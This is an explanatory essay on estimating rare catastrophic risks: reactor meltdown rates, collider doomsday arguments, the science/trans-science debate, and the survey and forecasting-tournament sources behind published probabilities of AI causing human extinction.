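| Accidents with a large release (Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents that melted a core (also Three Mile Island) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Individual reactors whose cores melted | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
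| The same five, plus four smaller cases of melted fuel | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

The smaller cases are Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. People who exclude them note that these were experimental or early designs, and that only a little fuel melted at Saint-Laurent. Many Western engineers would also exclude Chernobyl, because its design was unstable at low power and lacked a Western-style containment building. Critics answer that a rate for the world's reactors has to include all the designs that were built. Without Chernobyl, there are still two core-melt accidents, in only slightly fewer reactor-years.

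Fukushima should count as three events in an estimate of how many cores will melt, but as one in a statistical test, because a single wave caused all three meltdowns.

Assessments of existing reactors commonly give between one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years and one in 100,000. If the average had been one in 100,000, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 900. At Rasmussen's one in 20,000 it would have been 8 per cent, and at one in 10,000 it would have been 32 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the lowest figures as an average for the world's reactors, casts some doubt on Rasmussen's, and is consistent with the highest. But three events are too few to measure the rate precisely, and a 90 per cent interval runs from one in 2,600 reactor-years to one in 24,000.

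The past average may also be a poor guide to present reactors. After each accident, companies changed their equipment and training, which should have lowered the risk. Many assessments had paid little attention to floods and earthquakes, and later ones can include them. But these improvements mostly deal with failures that engineers now know about, and Weinberg worried about the ones nobody had identified. The makers of newer reactors calculate core-melt rates of one in a million per reactor per year, or lower. If the world's roughly 400 reactors all had a rate of one in a million, there would be about one core melt every 2,500 years on average, so operating experience could not confirm the figure in any useful time. An early accident could still show that it was too low.

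### Ranking weaknesses

A risk assessment can be useful even when its total is doubtful, because many errors in the data cancel when an engineer compares two designs or two faults. In the example with two pumps, taking one out of service raises the chance of losing both roughly 20-fold, from about one in 20,000 to one in 1,000. If the pumps' true failure rate is double what the engineer assumed, both figures about double and the ratio between them hardly changes.

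Hendrie's statement relied on this difference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed its staff to use the study to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. The staff could calculate absolute failure rates only where they had enough data. The commission still combines the numbers with engineering judgement, and inspectors use them to decide how seriously to take a fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump that turns out to have been broken for some time.

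Three Mile Island partly supports this use. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had focused on. The accident began with a routine disturbance and became a small leak, so the team was right about where the danger lay, even if its estimate of the total risk was too low.

Comparisons have weaknesses too. In the pump example, if shared faults caused 10 per cent of failures instead of 5, losing one pump would multiply the risk by about 10, not 20. A failure that nobody has listed could also affect one design more than the other.

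### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Engineers eventually had reactor accidents to count. Physicists have several times had to judge whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, without any record of such accidents to draw on.

At Los Alamos in the 1940s, scientists considered whether an atomic bomb could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Three of them concluded from well-established physics that it was unreasonable to expect one, and gave no probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project, had been ready to stop the bomb tests if the chance was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) found nothing in the original analysis from which anyone could have derived such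 a figure, so it was at best a subjective probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested to Kent through a colleague that Compton had made it up.

The issue returned in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same worry over its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Critics feared a black hole that would swallow the Earth, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei and convert them, one after another, until nothing else was left.

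The physicists' main evidence came from cosmic rays, high-speed particles from space that strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun without destroying either.

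The argument from natural collisions works best against the risk of a collapse of empty space, which would spread at nearly the speed of light from wherever it began. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, cited an estimate that 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned at Brookhaven. Dividing the planned number by the natural number gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk.

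Black holes and strangelets are harder to rule out. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it produces flies onward at great speed and might pass through the Earth or break up before doing harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and may leave a slow particle behind. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays therefore doesn't by itself show that colliders are safe.

Physicists addressed the problem for black holes in several steps. They expect any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, though nobody has observed this. If one did not evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped many like it long ago. Even if it were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays. A black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would have consumed those stars too, but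 astronomers observe that the stars have survived for a very long time.

*The Black Hole Case* describes how CERN's 2003 report relied on evaporation, while the 2008 review relied mainly on cosmic rays and stars. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that in 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek gave theoretical reasons why existing accelerators could not make black holes at all, and that advances in string theory later undermined those reasons. The 2008 argument has more observation behind it, but the experts had reached the same confident conclusion before they had that argument, partly on assumptions that did not last.

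### When the argument may be wrong

Model error is the possibility that the argument or model behind a probability is itself wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, the Oxford researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed how much it matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

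A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being unsound and that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is again one in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

Allowing for the possibility of a mistake raises the risk from the reported one in a billion to about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would not help. If the reported risk had been 10 per cent, the same correction would hardly have mattered.

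One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw isn't a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the explosion reached 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

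The safety argument for RHIC had a gap that went unnoticed until about five years after the machine started. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival alone is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They fixed the argument using data on when planets form, and calculated that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

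An error could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since even the argument that dropping a pencil is safe could be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world.

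They also recommend using several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. But as with the pumps, if 5 per cent of the failures came from a shared assumption, both would fail about 50 times as often.

Kent had noticed this difficulty in the collider debate. The cosmic-ray bounds depend on theory, so a mistake in the theory might undermine both the observational and theoretical arguments.

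### Kent's criticisms and the physicists' reply

Physicists tried to use the Moon's survival to estimate the strangelet risk, because the Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, showed that this evidence could be weak, since it limited the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth over five years only to about one in 1,000. They therefore turned to strangelets made in open space, which would drift into new stars and make them explode. From the observed rate of exploding stars, they estimated that the risk over ten years was below one in 50 million.

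In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for ways around both bounds. The Moon's surface contains plenty of iron but very little gold, so we could learn nothing from its survival if only the heaviest nuclei could make dangerous strangelets. And if strangelets lasted for a second, those made in space would decay long before they reached a star, but one made in a laboratory would have time to do damage. Kent did not claim that either possibility was likely, but he objected that the physicists had calculated very small bounds without asking how sure they were of their assumptions.

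Kent's 2003 paper converted the bounds into expected deaths. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of one in 50 million corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from the Moon, about one in 100,000, corresponds to 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He also compared the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, which capped some risks affecting only a handful of people at one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to a risk to everyone alive would require keeping it far below one in 10¹⁵ per year.

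These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk may well be zero. But an upper bound reassures people only if they would accept a risk of that size. In a note added in 2015, Kent also pointed out that the bounds assume a level of danger at which cosmic rays would have made an average of one killer strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving (the same figure as in Weinberg's reactor example), so its survival does not rule out a danger that large.

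The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the committee removed the phrase and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. De Rujula, who led CERN's panel, was less receptive and called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His objection is hard to defend if the bound is supposed to reassure people by itself, because whether a probability is low enough depends on how many people would die.

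In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalled much resistance from colleagues to this elementary point, and thought that such reassurances would meet stronger opposition today. The paper gives the weakest bound as one in 50,000, about twice the figure left by his own 2015 correction. But Kent also warned that anyone can imagine a disaster with a tiny probability and enormous harm, and that if people had to act on every such story, rational decisions would become impossible. Before acting, he would want a defensible lower limit on the probability and a comparison with other dangers.

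The strongest part of the physicists' reply rests on theory rather than on evidence from the Moon or the stars. Jaffe and colleagues argued that a disaster could happen only if strange matter was stable in bulk, small pieces of it (strangelets) lasted long enough and had a negative charge, and a collider could make them. Theory counted against all four conditions. They added that no one can bound the risk if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and that a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

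In the formula, this amounts to saying that P(X|not A) is very small. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the correction for model error would be negligible. Ord and colleagues thought that nobody had much idea what value to use, and that a very low one needed its own argument. Kent did not challenge the theoretical case, and Jaffe and colleagues had good physical reasons for their confidence. But those reasons show only that the Earth is safe if the known laws of physics hold in these collisions. Neither the physicists nor their critics could calculate how likely the laws are to fail in the particular way that would be fatal, so any estimate is a matter of judgement.

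## Is there a real line between science and trans-science?

Since 1972 scientists have learned a good deal about low doses of radiation, and somewhat less about how often reactors fail. If research can bring trans-scientific questions closer to science, the term may not describe a real class of questions. Some critics think Weinberg grouped unlike questions together, and others think people draw the boundary wherever it suits them. Several philosophers have gone further and denied that scientists can keep values out of their ordinary results.

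### Questions that science cannot answer yet

Brooks found Weinberg's distinction useful for discussing political controversies, but he wanted to separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Weinberg's examples include both kinds.

| Weinberg's example | Kind of question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent | Not yet answerable | Better instruments could reduce the number of mice |
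| Whether a pollutant is completely harmless | Never answerable | An experiment can only show that any harm is below some limit |
| How often existing reactors have catastrophic accidents | Not yet answerable | Operating experience accumulates |
| How likely an earthquake is to destroy Hoover Dam | Partly answerable | Geologists can find traces of past earthquakes, but there is only one such dam |
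| What Khrushchev would do in 1962 | Never answerable, in Weinberg's view | The outcome depended on one person on one occasion |
| Whether to fund physics or biology | Never answerable | The choice depends on values |

The entry on harmless pollutants follows from arithmetic. If each animal has a chance p of falling ill from a dose, the chance that none of N animals falls ill is (1 − p)ᴺ. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, so a result with no illness shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk is below 3/N. A larger experiment lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. The American legal scholar Wagner quotes a similar calculation in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). To show that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, experimenters would have to feed it to three million animals and keep three million more for comparison,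 for a year and a half to two years. Even then, the true risk could be one in two million.

The mouse question is different because it concerns an effect of a definite size. The experiment needed eight billion mice largely because mutations were so hard to see. The control rate of about 5 in 100,000 mice probably came from counting visible changes due to a handful of genes. If geneticists could instead sequence each mouse's DNA and count 20 new mutations in every animal, the formula for the size of the experiment would give about 22,000 mice.

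That figure is too hopeful. Most new mutations change single letters of DNA, whereas X-rays tend to delete or rearrange longer stretches, so the increase in the total would probably be well below half a per cent. If it were 0.05 per cent, the experiment would need about 2.2 million mice. It would still be impractical, but only because of the limits of current instruments, which can improve. Weinberg himself mentioned that many problems in social science had needed more calculation than any available staff could do until computers arrived.

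People have sometimes been wrong to say that science could never answer a question. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. By the 1860s astronomers were working it out from starlight.

An official who has to decide this year must do so without a scientific answer to either kind of question, but the kind of question affects what the official should do next. If the answer may come later, it makes sense to pay for research, prefer policies that can be reversed, and set a date to review the decision. If the answer will never come, waiting for more research only delays the decision. Brooks's point therefore refines Weinberg's idea without undermining it.

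### Degrees of uncertainty

Every scientific result is somewhat uncertain, so perhaps every question is a little trans-scientific and the term marks no boundary. Wagner responds by describing a spectrum. One end has results that almost all scientists accept, such as the acceleration of a falling object. The middle has matters of scientific judgement, where scientists with different experience interpret the same data differently. The other end has questions for which nobody can carry out the necessary experiment.

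The ends of the spectrum are far apart. Suppose that a high dose of a chemical gives liver tumours to 40 per cent of rats, compared with 10 per cent of untreated rats. An experiment with 50 rats in each group would almost always detect the difference. Testing whether the same chemical causes one extra cancer per million at the dose found in drinking water would take six million rodents, 60,000 times as many, and the result still wouldn't show what the chemical does to people. Both answers would have a margin of error, but an agency could realistically get only the first, which would take a couple of years.

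The dispute over emergency cooling systems, which Weinberg called scientific, falls between these cases. He feared that political pressure from the licensing hearings would force a decision before scientists had finished debating. By his working criterion, the question was trans-scientific for a board that had to rule within months but scientific for an agency writing rules for the next decade. In December 1978 engineers in Idaho ran the first test of emergency cooling in a small working reactor built for the purpose, and the fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted.

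So the distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, provided that people say which decision they have in mind. Wagner drew the boundary more loosely. She also counted a question as trans-scientific if scientists were split into camps with very different answers, even if they saw their dispute as one of scientific judgement. She acknowledged that this was over-broad. It would also let a company make a scientific question trans-scientific by funding scientists to form a second camp. Weinberg's criterion is harder to manipulate because it depends on what could be found out through research, whatever experts currently say.

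### Who draws the boundary?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, raised a more political objection. In the United States, opponents of a new regulation pick apart the scientific claims behind it, and regulators need a plausible scientific case to defend it. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) argued that the parties therefore negotiate where science ends, and use terms such as "trans-science" to claim the right to interpret the evidence. Calling a question policy rather than science gives politicians, courts and the public more say in what would otherwise be left to experts.

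One example comes from the early 1980s, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was deciding whether to regulate formaldehyde, which causes nasal tumours in rats. In 1981 agency officials held several closed meetings with the formaldehyde industry. According to Wagner, the official in charge called them "exclusively scientific". The following February the agency decided against regulation and insisted that assessing the risk was a scientific matter, not a legal one. Two years later, under a new head, it reached the opposite conclusion from the same information. By calling the first decision scientific, officials had made it look as though they had no choice.

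Scientists sometimes use the boundary to give up authority. In 1994 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, considered whether to recommend assumptions for the EPA to use where evidence was lacking. Some members thought experts had a duty to advise because they understood the science best. The majority declined because they worried that their preferences might differ from the public's.

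Weinberg's term can also help one side in these arguments. A speech published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, described the EPA's risk assessments as trans-science because nobody can directly test their estimates for very low doses. The description is accurate, but it also suits an organisation that wants the agency to regulate less.

*Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes how the EPA defended its ban on the pesticide DDT in 1972 with seven principles for identifying substances that cause cancer. By 1975 it had 17, and in 1985 the White House science office published 31 for the whole government. The agency had hoped that explaining its assumptions would make its conclusions more secure, but doing so gave opponents more to attack. By the mid-1980s, scientific positions on cancer risk closely matched political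 positions on the environment.

This history shows that people try to move the boundary for their own advantage, but not that they can put it anywhere they like. If someone calls a question scientific, others can ask which study would settle it, how long it would take and what it would cost. If someone calls it trans-scientific, others can propose a study and ask what is wrong with it. The calculation that a study would need six million rodents comes out the same whether a chemical company or an environmental group does it.

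Jasanoff's later paper *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993) offers a partial answer, which is that the parties may also disagree about what counts as a good study. Molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists, for example, may have different standards for an adequately controlled experiment. A scientist may insist in public on comparing exposed subjects only with others studied at the same time, although many colleagues also use older records. University researchers usually share standards, but regulators often use studies that cross several fields, and they work under legal deadlines with much more money at stake.

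This limits Weinberg's idea. When people say that a study would settle a question, they mean it would do so for some group of competent judges, and those judges may disagree. The difficulty matters most for borderline questions. It matters less for clear cases such as detecting one extra cancer in a million, which would be infeasible under any reasonable standard for controls.

### Policy choices presented as science

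Wagner accused American agencies of a "science charade". She meant that they exaggerated how much science had contributed to their standards for toxic substances, and so avoided answering for their policy choices.

Her account begins with laws that require an agency to find a level of exposure that protects health, as if scientists could measure it. In practice, the agency has to answer many smaller questions. To set a limit for formaldehyde in drinking water, for example, it first has to decide whether to count benign tumours in test animals or only malignant ones. Experiments can then show how many tumours high doses cause. But the agency has to choose a curve for estimating the effect of low doses, and a factor, often 100, for how much more sensitive people are than animals. Scientists can help again by estimating how much water an adult drinks.

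These choices can matter more than the data. In one assessment of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, estimates ranged from one death per billion exposed people to 1,200 cancers per million, depending on the curve used. Even allowing for the difference between deaths and cases, the range was roughly a millionfold.

An agency could say which assumption it had chosen at each gap and why, but Wagner found that agencies tended to publish a single figure with a long technical justification. Outsiders could not easily see where the science stopped, so they could not challenge the choices. She thought some officials did this deliberately, while others mistook a policy choice for a technical one. In some cases, agency scientists filled the gaps with their own values. In others, they kept looking for scientific answers that did not exist, and the agency never set a standard.

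Her most detailed example is the limit on ozone in city air. In the late 1970s EPA scientists could justify limits from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. The agency thought the evidence of harm was fairly clear at 0.15, but the law also required a margin of safety. White House economists worried about the cost of a strict limit, while a senior EPA official wanted to keep the existing limit of 0.08. The agency proposed 0.10 in 1978 and settled on 0.12 in 1979.

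The EPA's head, Douglas Costle, said in an interview two years later that the number "was a value judgment". The official explanation had given little sign of this, with some fifteen pages on the scientific case and four sentences on the economic effects. When both industry and environmentalists sued, a federal court upheld the limit, finding that the EPA had used the relevant studies rationally.

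The agency had a legal reason not to mention cost. It interpreted the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider cost when setting such limits, and a federal court confirmed that reading in 1980. Costle could hardly have given a compromise between health and cost as his published reason, so the law gave officials an incentive to present the decision as purely scientific.

Costle's admission is strong evidence about the ozone limit. Wagner's claim that the same thing happened with virtually every toxic standard after the late 1970s has weaker support, because few decisions had been studied so closely from the inside. Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, called her thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases". As counsel for the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, Conrad had a professional interest in criticising regulators, but Wagner's examples include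 decisions that favoured industry.

Neither Wagner nor Jasanoff refutes Weinberg. Wagner's complaint depends on Weinberg's distinction, because if there were no difference between finding harm at 0.15 and choosing a limit of 0.12, Costle would have had nothing to conceal. Jasanoff's history is a warning about Wagner's remedy, which was to make agencies separate science from policy and have courts check the result. The EPA published more and more of its assumptions about cancer, but the arguments continued. Still, publishing an assumption lets people see who made the choice and what the alternatives were, even if they keep arguing.

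Wagner and Jasanoff also blur Weinberg's distinction between an unknown fact and the policy adopted while it is unknown. Wagner uses "policy" for almost any decision that does not rest on an experiment, including a guess, and Jasanoff describes trans-science as a grey area between science and policy. But the effect of a low dose of formaldehyde does not depend on anyone's policy, even though an agency chooses what to assume about the effect until somebody can measure it.

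### Values inside the evidence

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements even when they are doing ordinary science. His argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis about the world completely certain.
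3. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A scientist would want much stronger evidence to accept that the drug was safe than to accept that the buckles were sound.

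Decision theory makes the fourth step exact. Let p be the probability that a substance is safe, let A be the harm done by wrongly calling it safe, and let B be the harm done by wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it safe has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × A is less than p × B, which means when:

p > A / (A + B)

If wrongly calling a substance safe is as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, any probability of safety above 50 per cent is enough to call it safe. If the first mistake is 99 times as bad as the second, the probability has to exceed 99 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to accept the hypothesis that the substance is safe.

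Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, rejected the first step in 1956. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to act on it. One result may serve many purposes, and a scientist cannot know them all. A vaccine might be safe enough for laboratory animals but not for children, so no single standard of acceptance would suit both uses. On this view, the scientist supplies p, and the people who use the result supply A and B.

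Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80 per cent, and so has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's degree of belief. Jeffrey seems right about private beliefs. But before publishing a figure, a scientist has to decide that the data and the calculation have been checked enough, and Rudner's argument applies to that decision.

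Heather Douglas made the objection more concrete in 2000 by looking at how scientists arrive at their probabilities:

1. To calculate a probability, scientists first have to collect and classify data and choose a model.
2. The evidence often does not determine these choices.
3. A wrong choice can make a danger look larger or smaller than it is.
4. If scientists can foresee harm from such mistakes, they should take it into account, as other people should.
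5. Values can therefore affect the probability itself, as well as the decision about what to do with it.

One of her main examples was a 1978 study in which rats ate food containing dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about which ones showed cancer.

Suppose, for example, that 50 rats receive a chemical, and 10 of them have clear tumours and another 8 have doubtful ones. Of 50 untreated rats, 5 have clear tumours and none has a doubtful one. If the pathologist leaves out the doubtful cases, the chemical appears to add 10 tumours per 100 rats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Including them raises the figure to 26 per 100, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With a straight-line model, the estimated risk at every low dose would also be 2.6 times as high. A pathologist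 who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm has a reason to include the doubtful cases, and one with the opposite worry has a reason to leave them out.

Jasanoff found that when facts are uncertain and methods are disputed, experts' readings of the data partly reflect which of these two errors they are more willing to risk. This supports Douglas's account of how scientists behave, but it does not prove that they have to behave that way.

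Defenders of Jeffrey's position can reply that the pathologist should report both counts, which would work well in this example. But a real assessment may involve dozens of such choices, and even ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. Someone also has to decide which options are plausible enough to include. Reporting a range greatly reduces the influence of one scientist's values but cannot eliminate it.

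In her later work, Douglas distinguished between using values to decide how much evidence is enough, which she thought was often legitimate, and using them in place of evidence, which she thought was not. A scientist may ask for stronger proof that a drug is safe because a mistake could kill people, but may not treat anyone's wish for the drug to be safe as evidence that it is.

If Rudner and Douglas are right, Weinberg could not define science as the value-free part of an inquiry. But his practical sense does not require science to be value-free, because it concerns whether feasible research could answer a question. Research can also make differences in values matter less. In the invented example, a second experiment with 500 rats in each group would probably show an effect even if the pathologist ignored every doubtful slide.

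### A distinction that depends on the decision

The formula for accepting a hypothesis lets us restate Weinberg's distinction in a way that allows for these objections. Suppose several people must decide whether to treat a chemical as safe. They judge the possible mistakes differently, so some would need the probability that it is safe to be above 50 per cent, and the most cautious would need it to be above 99 per cent. If every defensible analysis of the evidence puts the probability above 99 per cent, they can all accept that the chemical is safe, and their different values don't affect this decision.

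If the analyses give anything from 60 to 95 per cent, the evidence does not settle the matter. The question is an unsolved scientific one if a feasible study could bring the analyses into agreement before the decision has to be made. If no such study exists, the question is trans-scientific for that decision. This is a matter of degree, since the gap between the available evidence and the evidence needed can be small or enormous. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz later proposed the name "post-normal science" for work on urgent questions of this sort, where the stakes are high and people disagree about values.

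This version does not help someone who refuses to accept any risk. Such a person would need a 100 per cent probability of safety, which no experiment can provide, so every safety question would count as trans-scientific. The distinction is useful only among people who can say what evidence would be enough.

It also explains a puzzling remark Weinberg made about radiation. The original American rules allowed reactors to expose groups of people nearby to an average of 170 millirem a year. By 1972 engineers could build reactors that released a hundredth of that or less, and Weinberg thought this had moved the question of the permissible dose towards science. The remark is puzzling because smaller doses are harder to study. If the effect is proportional to the dose, testing a dose 100 times smaller would take 10,000 times as many mice. Nobody had learned what low doses do, but regulators could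 now set a much lower limit at little cost, so their decision depended less on knowing.

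## Where do the published probabilities of AI extinction come from?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from far below 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Most come from surveys of AI researchers, from forecasting tournaments, or from arguments that break the disaster into steps and assign a probability to each. Survey respondents answer once, whereas tournament participants give their forecasts after weeks of argument. In the step-by-step arguments, one person estimates the probability of each step and combines the estimates into a total.

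### Surveys of AI researchers

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was the third in a series that AI Impacts, a Californian research group, began in 2016. The group wrote to people who had recently published in six leading venues for AI research, and about 15 per cent replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of these 2,778 researchers. The main question on extinction, which set no deadline, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

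The 1,321 people who saw this question gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. For example, answers of 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent have the same median and mean as the survey. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the result as either 5 or 16 per cent.

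The large sample makes the estimate of the average opinion quite precise. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 23/√1321, or about 0.6 points. But the standard error describes only how well the survey measured the opinions of people like its respondents, and it would be just as small if they all shared the same misconception about AI.

AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents different versions of the question. One asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from all causes involving AI, because it is only one of them. Yet the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 19.4 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a 3-point difference between the means of groups this size. A likely explanation is that people find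 an outcome more believable when the question supplies a cause.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, says that the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. The group analysed 1,580 replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

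The doubling of the median overstates how far opinion moved towards higher risk. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from one popular answer to the next. In Portfolio's combined results for the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25. If a few more had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have been well below 10 again. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents had given at least 10 per cent, depending on the version.

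The low response rate is a more serious problem. About 760 people gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which is 4 per cent of those invited. If everyone who did not answer would have given a lower figure, only 4 per cent of the invited researchers hold this view, and if all of them would have given a higher one, 96 per cent do. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody can tell from the survey alone where the true share lies between them. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is. The group paid participants in 2023 and told them little about the content beforehand, which would have made it harder for people with strong views on extinction to opt in. The bias could also run the other way, because the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which the group takes its names,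 so their staff are probably under-represented.

Wording can matter even more for other predictions in the same survey. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the year was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close, and the researchers do not fully understand why they are 56 years apart. If answers about when the technology will arrive depend this much on wording, respondents may not have a settled view of what it will do.

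The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a similar question before the speakers began, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI risk than most, and the organisers had also changed the question to ask about unimpeded AI development.

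### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. According to Hadshar, the tournament had four stages between June and October. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others in their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

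The AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion changed few minds. A common explanation is that superforecasters tend to start with how often new technologies have caused disasters of this size, which is never so far, and adjust upwards. People who study AI tend to reason from how a machine that might outthink its makers would differ from earlier technologies.

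Forecasts as low as 0.38 per cent raise a further difficulty, because few people have practice with small probabilities. In work published in 2023, the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they completed the phrase "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events for comparison. Superforecasters are much more careful with numbers, but the result is a reason for caution about surveys that offer people a scale from 0 to 100.

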